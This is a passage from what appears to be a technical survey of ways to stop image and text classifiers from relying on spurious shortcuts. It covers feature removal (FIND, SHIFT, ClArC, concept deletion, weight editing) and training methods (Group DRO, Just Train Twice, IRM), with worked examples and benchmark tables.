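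A network could satisfy a gradient penalty and still rely on the wrong feature, even if nobody intended to deceive. Suppose a watermark's opacity $w$ is always 0 or 1 in the training images. Let the log-odds of "smiling" be −4 up to $w = 0.4$, rise steadily to 4 at $w = 0.6$, and stay there. The gradient is zero at both 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero, yet the watermark changes the probability from 1.8% to 98.2%. A zero gradient rules out the shortcut only if it holds at all the values in between. Training images with opacities between 0.4 and 0.6 would make the penalty nonzero, and the loss on counterexamples with the watermark added or removed would directly penalise the wrong predictions.

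The comparison by Friedrich and colleagues suggests that image classifiers don't usually respond so extremely to the penalty. On the clothing pictures, penalising the input gradient reduced its wrong-reason score from 25.0% to 0.0%. The scores for Grad-CAM and LIME, which the penalty did not target, fell only from 34.8% to 24.2% and from 57.6% to 27.4%, so the input gradient's score probably overstates the repair. But test accuracy on pictures with random patches rose by 31 points, so the penalty must have changed the classifier's predictions as well as its explanations. On the skin lesions, accuracy did not rise, and better explanations alone can't establish that the classifier improved. A developer could test this by adding patches to pictures of malignant lesions and checking whether the predictions change.

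## Removing a feature inside the network

A penalty weakens a shortcut indirectly, over many training steps. If a developer can find where the network represents the shortcut, they can suppress it there, sometimes without further training. They may find it in a single unit, a direction in the activations, a named concept or a layer's weights. Suppressing that part can also remove useful information if it represents much besides the shortcut.

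### Switching off units

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people switch off the internal features of a text classifier. The classifiers in the paper were convolutional networks with 30 features in the layer before the output. Each feature responds to phrases of two, three or four words and takes its value from the phrase that activates it most. FIND collects these phrases from the training texts and displays them as a word cloud, with stronger responses in larger type. Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it suited, if any. FIND disabled a feature when the majority's answer differed from the class the network used it for.

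The disabling takes place in the final layer, which computes

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)f + b\big).$$

Here $f$ holds the 30 feature values, $W$ and $b$ are the layer's weights and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Every entry of the mask $Q$ starts at 1. Setting its $i$-th column to zero disconnects feature $i$ from every class. FIND then fine-tunes the final layer on the original training data, keeping the features and the mask fixed.

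On the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, the workers' answers disabled 14.3 of the 30 features on average. Many phrases for atheism again contained people's names, such as Keith and Schneider. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on held-out posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages about religion. Deleting words from the training data had produced the same pattern.

Features that mix a shortcut with relevant evidence are harder to deal with. In a classifier that distinguished surgeons from nurses by their biographies, some features responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise". Most workers kept these features because surgery is relevant. Disabling the features workers rejected still reduced the gender gap in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149.

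In a classifier of abusive posts, though, the workers' choices increased the gender bias. They had kept features that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. One annotator then disabled every feature with gendered words, 18 of the 30, which reduced the bias on that dataset but lowered F1 by 4%. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's claim that FIND handles this bias well is true only under this stricter rule of disabling all gendered features.

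Inspection is also slow for larger networks, such as the standard version of BERT, which has 768 features in the corresponding layer. The word clouds were less informative for LSTMs.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that one feature may detect several patterns, so disabling it to remove the harmful ones also removes the useful ones.

Even if every unit detected only one concept, the problem with the abusive posts would remain, because a feature that detects insults to women arguably detects one concept that combines the core feature with the shortcut. A network can also spread one concept over many neurons.

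### Sparse autoencoders

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, look for better units than neurons, which often respond to several unrelated concepts. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature in this input, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part the dictionary doesn't capture. Training keeps $\varepsilon(x)$ small and penalises the size of the strengths, so most of them are zero for any one input. The dictionary has 64 times as many features as $x$ has dimensions. Crowd workers found its features much easier to interpret than neurons.

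The repair method SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) starts with a classifier built on a language model. SHIFT estimates how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero. The simplest estimate multiplies the feature's strength by the slope of the output with respect to that feature, so a feature with strength 3 and slope 0.5 contributes about 1.5. A more accurate version uses slopes at ten points between zero and the feature's actual strength. A person then looks at what activates the most influential features, decides which are irrelevant to the task, and has SHIFT set those to zero.

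Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, gender predicted the profession perfectly, so no example showed whether the classifier should use gender or profession. The table gives percentages on balanced test data. "Gender" is how often the output matches the person's gender, and 50% means the output carries no information about gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
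|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Features chosen automatically | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Neurons chosen automatically | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

After SHIFT and retraining, the classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data. Although the automatic versions used balanced data to find the units most responsible for predicting gender, they did worse in the worst group than the version in which a person read the features. Removing neurons had much less effect than removing dictionary features. The language model had only 70 million parameters, so the comparison may not hold for larger models.

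The dictionary misses part of the activations, $\varepsilon(x)$, which accounts for 1–15% of their variance and could still contain information about gender. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, which captured some of what a general autoencoder had missed. Removing the features improved the classifier more than any other step in the procedure.

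*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared SHIFT on three language models with CircuitLasso, which ranks features using a sparse linear classifier. CircuitLasso predicted professions about as accurately as SHIFT and kept gender leakage near 50%, with fewer features and much less computing time. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated version of SHIFT to score autoencoders by how well a classifier works after features are removed.

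All these tests use the same collection of biographies and the same shortcut. Gender features are easy to recognise in a list because words such as "she" and "his" activate them. SHIFT doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut beforehand, but the tests don't show how often a person would recognise a less familiar one.

### Projecting out a direction

Image networks may represent a shortcut as a direction instead of a unit. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of repairs based on concept vectors. The projective version, P-ClArC, changes the activations $a$ at one layer to

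$$h(a) = a - v\,v^\top(a - z),$$

where $v$ is the shortcut's concept vector, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the mean activation of images without the shortcut. The product $v^\top(a-z)$ measures how far the image lies from that mean along $v$. P-ClArC subtracts exactly this distance, so every image ends up with the same component along $v$.

Suppose $a = (2, 4)$, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the reference point's component along $v$ is 1. The activation's component is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 4 = 4.4$, which is 3.4 above the reference. P-ClArC therefore subtracts $3.4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, 2.72)$ and leaves $(-0.04, 1.28)$. If the later layers use the first axis for a core feature, that feature's value has dropped from 2 to $-0.04$. With a shortcut direction of $(0, 1)$, the result would have been $(2, 1)$, with the core feature unchanged.

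P-ClArC thus assumes that the network represents everything else at right angles to $v$. When this is false, the projection also changes the activations of images without the shortcut. For example, if two such images have activations $(2, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$, P-ClArC changes these to $(1.88, -0.16)$ and $(3.16, -1.12)$, so the difference in the core feature shrinks from 2 to 1.28.

A developer can merge the projection into the weights of the next linear layer, so the repair needs no further training. Anders and colleagues describe this as suppressing a shortcut rather than unlearning it, because the network's other weights stay the same.

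One ImageNet example shows how a concept vector can represent the wrong thing. Some pictures of stoles had rounded corners, but all of these showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the vector encoded both the corners and the stole. The projection reduced the relevance of the corners at an early layer, but at a later layer it mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, the object to be recognised.

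#### Teaching the network to ignore the direction

The augmentative version, A-ClArC, fine-tunes the network while adding the shortcut to examples from all classes, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The developer can add it to the images or, using the concept vector, to the activations. In the second case, the developer freezes the layers up to that point, because changing them would alter what the vector represents.

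Anders and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the examples of one class. When they gave every test digit that colour, the accuracy of some networks fell from about 99% to as low as 10%. Fine-tuning with A-ClArC restored almost all of the lost accuracy. On ImageNet, adding the shortcut to the images helped with a conspicuous jigsaw pattern but hardly at all with a small watermark on pictures of garbage trucks.

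Adding the concept vector to the activations appeared to work much better, but in this test the researchers also used the vector to create the test cases, so the result can't show whether it represents the intended shortcut. They checked this with heatmaps and found that the vector for one coloured pattern represented that pattern poorly.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, added a penalty to the family. RR-ClArC fine-tunes the layers above the concept vector with the extra loss

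$$L_{RR} = \big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $f(a)$ is the output that these layers compute from the activations. The loss is zero if a small step along $v$ leaves the output unchanged. It resembles the penalty of Ross and colleagues, but it acts on a direction in the activations, so nobody has to mark pixels.

This matters for shortcuts that have no specific location in the image, such as brightness. Dreyer and colleagues brightened hand X-rays from one age group and trained three networks to estimate bone age. The table gives accuracy in percent on normal test images and with every test image brightened.

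| Method | VGG-16, normal | VGG-16, bright | ResNet-18, normal | ResNet-18, bright | EfficientNet-B0, normal | EfficientNet-B0, bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.8 | 49.8 | 75.1 | 46.3 | 78.2 | 44.3 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 78.8 | 49.8 | 74.5 | 47.9 | 78.4 | 49.6 |
| P-ClArC | 78.9 | 77.4 | 75.0 | 70.7 | 65.2 | 35.1 |
| A-ClArC | 77.8 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 78.0 | 54.2 |
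| RR-ClArC | 78.8 | 77.7 | 71.1 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 70.3 |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the shortcut across all four datasets and three networks, tying with P-ClArC once. It sometimes lowered accuracy on normal images, by up to about five percentage points. P-ClArC was nearly as good as RR-ClArC on the first network but made the third less accurate on both kinds of image. The input-gradient penalty did little because the marked region had to cover the whole image.

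The quality of the vector made a large difference. Vectors based on the covariance between activations and concept labels were over 90% aligned with the true change in activations, compared with less than 60% for those from linear classifiers. RR-ClArC also worked best with the better-aligned vectors.

The penalty can target one class. In another test, the researchers put timestamps on pictures of tench, a kind of fish. P-ClArC and A-ClArC lowered the accuracy for classes such as digital clocks, where similar digits are a core feature. RR-ClArC avoided this when it penalised only the output for tench. RR-ClArC added about 20% to the training time of VGG-16, compared with 73% for the input-gradient penalty. But it controls only the slope of the output, so a network could still respond to a large change along $v$, as in the earlier example of the watermark's opacity.

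#### Correcting only some images

Another way to limit the damage is to leave most images alone. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (*Reactive Model Correction*, 2024) found that photographs of skin lesions without a light reflection still differed considerably along the vector for one. Pale skin and white patches gave high values, and both could matter for the diagnosis. Their method, R-ClArC, applies the projection only if a condition holds. The condition can be that the network predicts a class associated with the shortcut, that a separate detector finds the shortcut in the image, or both.

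They corrected three shortcuts in the skin photographs: plasters, skin markings and reflections. The table gives accuracy in percent on photographs without these shortcuts ("clean") and on a test set with a reflection added to every photograph.

| Correction | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, reflection | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, reflection | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
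| None | 83.3 | 50.1 | 79.5 | 20.1 | 85.3 | 57.9 |
| P-ClArC | 61.0 | 45.1 | 63.8 | 56.8 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| R-ClArC, by predicted class | 83.3 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 47.7 | 78.6 | 65.7 |
| R-ClArC, by detector | 83.0 | 46.2 | 79.2 | 27.6 | 83.5 | 59.8 |
| R-ClArC, both conditions | 83.0 | 50.3 | 79.2 | 27.4 | 84.4 | 63.0 |

R-ClArC kept most of the accuracy that P-ClArC had lost on clean photographs, partly because a clean photograph that doesn't meet the condition gets the original prediction. On photographs with reflections, a harder test, the benefit depended on the condition. With VGG-16, P-ClArC raised accuracy on these from 20.1% to 56.8%, but R-ClArC with both conditions reached only 27.4%. Bareeva and colleagues explain that the conditions sometimes fail to trigger a needed correction.

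In one experiment with artificial birds, VGG-16's accuracy after correction with R-ClArC stayed at 98.8% on clean images and at 27.3% on images with a planted green box. A developer who tested the network only on clean images would see that the correction hadn't reduced accuracy, but would miss that it hadn't improved accuracy on images with the box.

### Deleting a named concept

In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network gives each image a score for every concept in a list, and a simple layer, usually linear, predicts the class from these scores. A developer who sees "beach" among the concepts for waterbirds can delete it without having to search for a direction.

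But deletion alone can make the classifier worse. Suppose the final layer adds 3 points for water and 1 for a seabird's beak, subtracts 2, and predicts "waterbird" if the total is positive. A waterbird on water scores 2, while one on land scores −1. After someone deletes the water concept, every waterbird scores −1 and the classifier classifies them all as landbirds, because the network had learned to detect beaks but had given them too little weight. Deletion can also remove too little, since the remaining concepts may still carry information about the deleted one.

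*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) compared deletion with two kinds of retraining. Six people chose the concepts to delete in two models, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM. PIP-Net represents its 100–200 concepts as typical image patches, while Post-hoc CBM has about 10–30 concepts described in words. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, another image collection with known shortcuts.

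| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Deletion | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Deletion helped PIP-Net slightly but harmed Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the shorter list of concepts had left Post-hoc CBM more dependent on the shortcut. Ordinary retraining didn't reliably solve the problem because the shortcut still predicted the labels in the training data. On Waterbirds, the retrained Post-hoc CBM relied on "water" and "bamboo" in place of the deleted background concepts.

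Their own method, CBDebug, also corrects the data before retraining. It uses the model's scores for the deleted concepts as approximate shortcut labels, so nobody has to label the images. It then makes a copy of these scores with the class labels shuffled, which breaks the link between shortcut and class, and trains a small classifier to tell the shuffled data from the original. If this classifier gives example $i$ a probability $\eta_i$ of coming from the shuffled data, the example's weight is

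$$u_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1-\eta_i}.$$

In the earlier watermark example, the four groups have 490, 10, 10 and 490 images. Shuffling the labels would give about 250 in each. An ideal classifier would therefore give each image in the small groups a weight of 250/10 = 25 and each image in the large groups a weight of 250/490 = 0.51, so that all four groups count equally.

Very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters images with low weights. It pastes or blends a deleted concept into them and keeps their labels. For example, it might add bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water. With Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, reweighting alone did slightly better (55.6%) than the full method. Results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points for CBDebug, so this difference is weak evidence that reweighting alone works better.

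A language model could also choose which concepts to remove. When it did, deletion alone reduced Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.8% to 2.5%, while CBDebug raised it to 58.3%. On celebrity portraits, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. CBDebug treats a concept as wrong for every class, so it can't keep stripes as evidence for zebras while removing them as evidence for horses.

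### Rewriting a rule in the weights

A developer can change the weights that respond to a feature instead of changing activations each time the network runs. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method from *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2021). If a classifier fails to recognise cars with wooden wheels, the 2021 method edits one layer so that wooden wheels produce the activations normally associated with a car.

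The method treats the layer's weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value $Wk$ for each input, or key, $k$. To make the key $k^*$ return a new value $v^*$, it changes the weights to

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top.$$

The matrix $C = KK^\top$ summarises the keys $K$ that the layer already handles, and the method chooses the vector $\Lambda$ to bring $W'k^*$ as close as possible to $v^*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(k^{*\top}C^{-1}k)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $k^* = (0, 1)$, the output for the key $(1, 0)$ stays the same, but the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ changes by 80% as much as the output for $k^*$. The edit can therefore affect related features, as P-ClArC's projection can.

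Yang and colleagues use the same kind of edit to remove a shortcut. They take the key from an image with the shortcut and the value from a copy without it. The edited layer should then respond to the image as it already responds to the copy.

They also choose the layer automatically, since the last one isn't always the best place to edit. The program gradually turns the image with the shortcut into the clean copy and calculates how much the activations in each layer contribute to the change in the output. These contributions add up to the same total in every layer, so the layers can be compared. The program weights the contributions by the direction of the edit and changes the layer with the highest score. It repeats this until the two copies give similar outputs or overall accuracy has fallen too far.

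One test used small photographs in ten classes, with an irrelevant pattern added to some images of one class. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Correction | Clean images used | All test images | Affected class, no pattern | Affected class, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 99.6 |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 88.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
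| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.4 | 76.8 | 79.3 |
| Weight edit, last layer | 1 | 93.2 | 96.7 | 98.9 |
| Weight edit, chosen layers | 1 | 92.9 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| Weight edit, chosen layers | 20 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.4 |

With 20 clean images, the edit made the pattern almost irrelevant without lowering overall accuracy. P-ClArC also produced a small gap between the last two columns, but only because the network could no longer recognise the class. A small gap alone therefore does not show that a repair worked.

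The table also leaves out images from other classes that contain the pattern, which the original classifier would be most likely to get wrong. In a separate test that partly fills this gap, the researchers planted a trigger that made a network assign images from other classes to a chosen class. Using one clean image, the edit reduced the trigger's success rate from 99.9% to 1.3% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning on one image reduced the success rate only to 73.1%. But the researchers had deliberately mislabelled the training images containing the trigger, so it was a stronger and more artificial signal than most shortcuts.

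The skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches are more realistic. Before the edit, the network correctly classified 87.5% of the benign lesions with a patch and 61.5% of those without. After an edit with ten manually cleaned images, it correctly classified 62.5% and 61.0%. The network no longer relied on the patch to classify lesions as benign, but it was no better at recognising benign lesions without one. The edit can only redirect images with a shortcut to activations that the network already produces for clean images, so it can't add a core feature that the network never learned.

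## Debugging during training without explanations

Training-time methods are meant to make the network learn the core feature from the start. Most use no explanations, but the developer has to supply other information, such as which group each training example belongs to.

### Why standard training picks shortcuts

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complex ones, and sometimes never learn the complex ones. This tendency, called simplicity bias, usually helps a network generalise, but it does harm when the shortcut is simpler than the core feature.

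In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) placed pictures of handwritten digits above photographs of vehicles. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random had almost no effect on the networks' outputs, although a network trained on the vehicles alone classified 95.4% of them correctly.

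Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones are more accurate. In another test, a single threshold on one input number predicted the label with 95% accuracy. Each of the other numbers predicted it perfectly, but only with six thresholds, because the classes alternated in seven bands. The networks used only the first number and stayed at about 95%. When Shah and colleagues removed that number, the networks learned the others and reached 100%.

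A shortcut can win because the network learns it faster. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, tracked a network's outputs for landbirds on land in Waterbirds, and the response to the background settled much earlier than the response to the bird. They prove for a simplified network that the shortcut dominates early training if

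$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. In the watermark example, $\alpha$ is 0.98, so the watermark dominates unless the mouth is at least 96% as strong a signal. During this phase, the network does worse than a coin toss on the minority groups.

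The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. With $N$ training examples, a rule $p$ costs

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

bits, where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed to correct its prediction for one example. The watermark rule is wrong for 2% of the faces, which costs about 0.14 bits per face. If a perfect rule for recognising smiles takes 500 bits more to describe, it becomes the cheaper rule only above about 3,500 faces. With 1,000 faces, the watermark rule is cheaper.

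Marty and colleagues tested this theory on coloured digits. The dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another closely matched the predicted sizes (correlation 0.976). More data from the same source can therefore help, even though it leaves the spurious correlation in place. It can also do harm when the images contain complicated patterns that predict the label better than the digit's shape does. In that case, the networks relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the patterns with more data.

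Memorisation also preserves the shortcut. Once a large network has memorised the 20 minority faces, their loss is close to zero, so training on them no longer teaches the network to use the mouth.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. For images, Bender and colleagues list changing colours (colour jitter), masking random patches, blending two images and their labels (mixup), and randomly redrawing images with a diffusion model. Such alterations weaken a shortcut only if they change it independently of the label and keep the label correct.

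Many common alterations fail this test on the watermarked faces. Colour jitter leaves the watermark in place. A random mask may cover the mouth, leaving the watermark as the only evidence for the label "smiling". Mixup might combine 70% of a watermarked smiling face with 30% of an unwatermarked serious face. The result is labelled "70% smiling" and has a watermark at 70% opacity, so the watermark predicts the label as well as it did before.

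Colour jitter is better suited to the tissue samples from two hospitals, because the shortcut there is a tint. But if the task is to recognise blond hair, jitter could turn the hair brown while the label stays "blond". A developer therefore has to know roughly what the shortcut is to choose an alteration. Random redrawing avoids this choice, but it made no difference on three of five datasets in the earlier comparison.

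For text, people can write the new examples. Bender and colleagues cite Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) as an example of this approach. Someone changes a text just enough to reverse its label, such as from "a gripping movie" to "a dull movie". The core feature changes with the label, while everything else, including any shortcut, stays the same. This would add some negative sentences with "movie" to the film reviews from which Idahl and colleagues had removed them all. The writer doesn't need to know that "movie" is a shortcut. But writers can introduce shortcuts of their own, as the crowd workers did when they used "never" to write contradictions.

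### Resampling and reweighting

Altering the rows of a table is difficult because the columns depend on one another. Instead, the developer can change how much each row counts in training, which also works for images and text. To give the groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490 faces the same total weight, the developer counts each minority example 49 times as much as each majority example. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each minority example by 49, while resampling draws each minority example 49 times as often. The developer could also discard majority examples until every group has ten, but that would leave only 40 of the 1,000 faces.

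Equal group weights can distort predicted probabilities. In the pneumonia data, about 11% of the patients died. If the groups are defined by asthma and death and all count equally, the model learns from data in which half of the patients die, and it would give a patient with an 11% risk a prediction of about 50%. Weighting each example by

$$\frac{P(y)\,P(s)}{P(y, s)}$$

avoids this. These are the weights that CBDebug estimates, and they make the label $y$ independent of the shortcut $s$ but keep the overall death rate. Even so, they can only remove the link between asthma and survival, not teach the model that asthma is dangerous.

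*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) lists tabular data as one of the areas where simplicity bias may do harm. The comparisons of training methods below use only images and text, so they are weak evidence about tabular data.

### Regularisation

Weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training) and early stopping limit how complex a function a network can learn, but none of them uses information about which feature is wrong. In the earlier example, where a core feature and a shortcut were identical in the training data, weight decay split the weight equally between them. When the shortcut is simpler, limiting complexity can favour it. In tests by Shah and colleagues, networks still relied only on the simplest feature when trained with weight decay or dropout.

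Regularisation greatly reduced the worst-group accuracy of standard training on Waterbirds. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, strong weight decay lowered it from 60.0% to 21.3%, and early stopping lowered it to 6.7%. The networks could no longer memorise exceptions such as the 56 waterbirds on land. They correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images with strong weight decay and 7.1% with early stopping. Overall test accuracy stayed above 93%, so the problem was hard to detect from that figure.

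### Group DRO

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Suppose a classifier that uses the watermark has a loss of 0.1 in the two majority groups and 3 in the two minority groups, while one that uses the mouth has a loss of 0.2 in every group. Standard training prefers the watermark, because its average loss is 0.158 compared with 0.2. Group DRO compares 3 with 0.2 and prefers the mouth.

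The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by $e^{\eta L}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size and $L$ is the example's loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then scales the network's update by the group's weight. With $\eta = 0.1$, a loss of 3 multiplies the weight by 1.35 and a loss of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.01, so the groups with high losses soon hold most of the weight. This takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

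Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO has little left to improve when a large network memorises every training example, because the worst group's training loss is then also close to zero. The method works only if regularisation prevents the network from fitting every example. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent for Waterbirds, the celebrity portraits and natural language inference. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger weight decay didn't help on the language task.

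| Regularisation | Birds, standard | Birds, Group DRO | Portraits, standard | Portraits, Group DRO | Language, standard | Language, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

The same regularisation that harms standard training makes Group DRO effective. When a network can't fit every example, the training objective determines which examples it fits poorly, and Group DRO prevents these from making up a whole group.

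Models still generalise worse on small groups. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. The added term is seven times as large for a group of 10 examples as for a group of 490. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

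With both methods tuned, Group DRO did slightly better than sampling equally from every group on birds (91.4% compared with 88.0%) and portraits (88.9% and 83.3%), and much better on language (77.7% and 64.8%). Equal sampling did worse than standard training on the language task, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group. Group DRO adjusts each group's weight according to how hard that group turns out to be, but it needs a group label for every training example.

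### Just Train Twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a classifier's mistakes in place of group labels for the training data. They train a first network for a limited number of epochs and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second network on the same data, with each collected example repeated $\lambda$ times. In the watermark example, a first network that had learned only the watermark would misclassify exactly the 20 minority faces, and $\lambda = 49$ would give all four groups equal weight.

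The method depends on stopping the first network at the right time. After too few epochs, its errors are a poor guide to the shortcut, and after too many, it has memorised the minority examples and makes no errors to collect. Stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked well on Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column is for detecting toxic online comments, where mentions of groups such as Muslims or women predict the label.

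| Method | Group labels for training | Birds | Portraits | Language | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Liu and colleagues calculate that their method closes 75% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO. But they chose the number of epochs, $\lambda$ and the other settings using a validation set with group labels. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on birds and 40.6% on portraits, below standard training in the table. A small labelled set was enough on Waterbirds, where 119 validation images gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, though half as many gave only 76.0%.

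Newer methods also depend on group information. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares use this information to select the final model, including those that train without it.

Wrong labels cause a different problem. Suppose 10% of the labels in the watermark example are wrong. The first network would then misclassify 98 mislabelled majority faces and only 18 correctly labelled minority faces, so most of the examples repeated for the second network would have wrong labels. Some newer methods correct labels before rebalancing the data. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes one that corrects each label by comparing the example with its nearest neighbours.

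### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses differences between data sources. It requires training data from several environments, such as hospitals or photo agencies, in which the shortcut predicts the label to different degrees. The network has a part $\Phi$ that extracts features and a final classifier $w$. Training looks for features such that one classifier is the best possible in every environment at once:

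$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_e(\,\cdot \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$.

Suppose both classes are equally common, and the watermark matches the label for 98% of the faces from one agency and 80% from another. The best log-odds for "smiling" when there is a watermark are $\log(0.98/0.02) = 3.9$ for the first agency and $\log(0.80/0.20) = 1.4$ for the second, so no single weight is best for both. If the mouth predicts the label correctly 95% of the time at both agencies, its best log-odds are 2.9 at both, so the method keeps the mouth as a feature.

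Nobody has to label the watermark or even know about it, but the developer needs to know which agency each example came from. The watermark's reliability must also differ between agencies, because if it were 98% reliable at both, it would pass the test as easily as the mouth.

### Do these methods beat standard training?

In several benchmarks, standard training did about as well as methods designed to prevent shortcuts. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) cite two earlier comparisons, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and by Joshi and colleagues, in which standard training was surprisingly robust once the researchers had tuned its settings thoroughly. Delzer and Bender cite further benchmarks with mixed results, where standard training sometimes matched or beat the specialised methods.

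Part of the explanation may be that "standard training" covers very different baselines. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% in the first experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, 62.6% in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), and 72.6% in *Just Train Twice*. Fazla and Hashemi got 81.2% by giving both classes equal weight, which requires no group labels. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so equal class weights also help the waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues report 86.7% for their method, which is 26.7 points above the lowest of these baselines but only 5.5 above the highest.

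Benchmarks also disagree about which method is best. Bell and colleagues analysed published results for 22 methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining, was second worst on NICO++, another image collection. They suspected that some benchmarks don't really test for shortcuts, so they defined a measure of how much the shortcut adds to the difficulty of a task:

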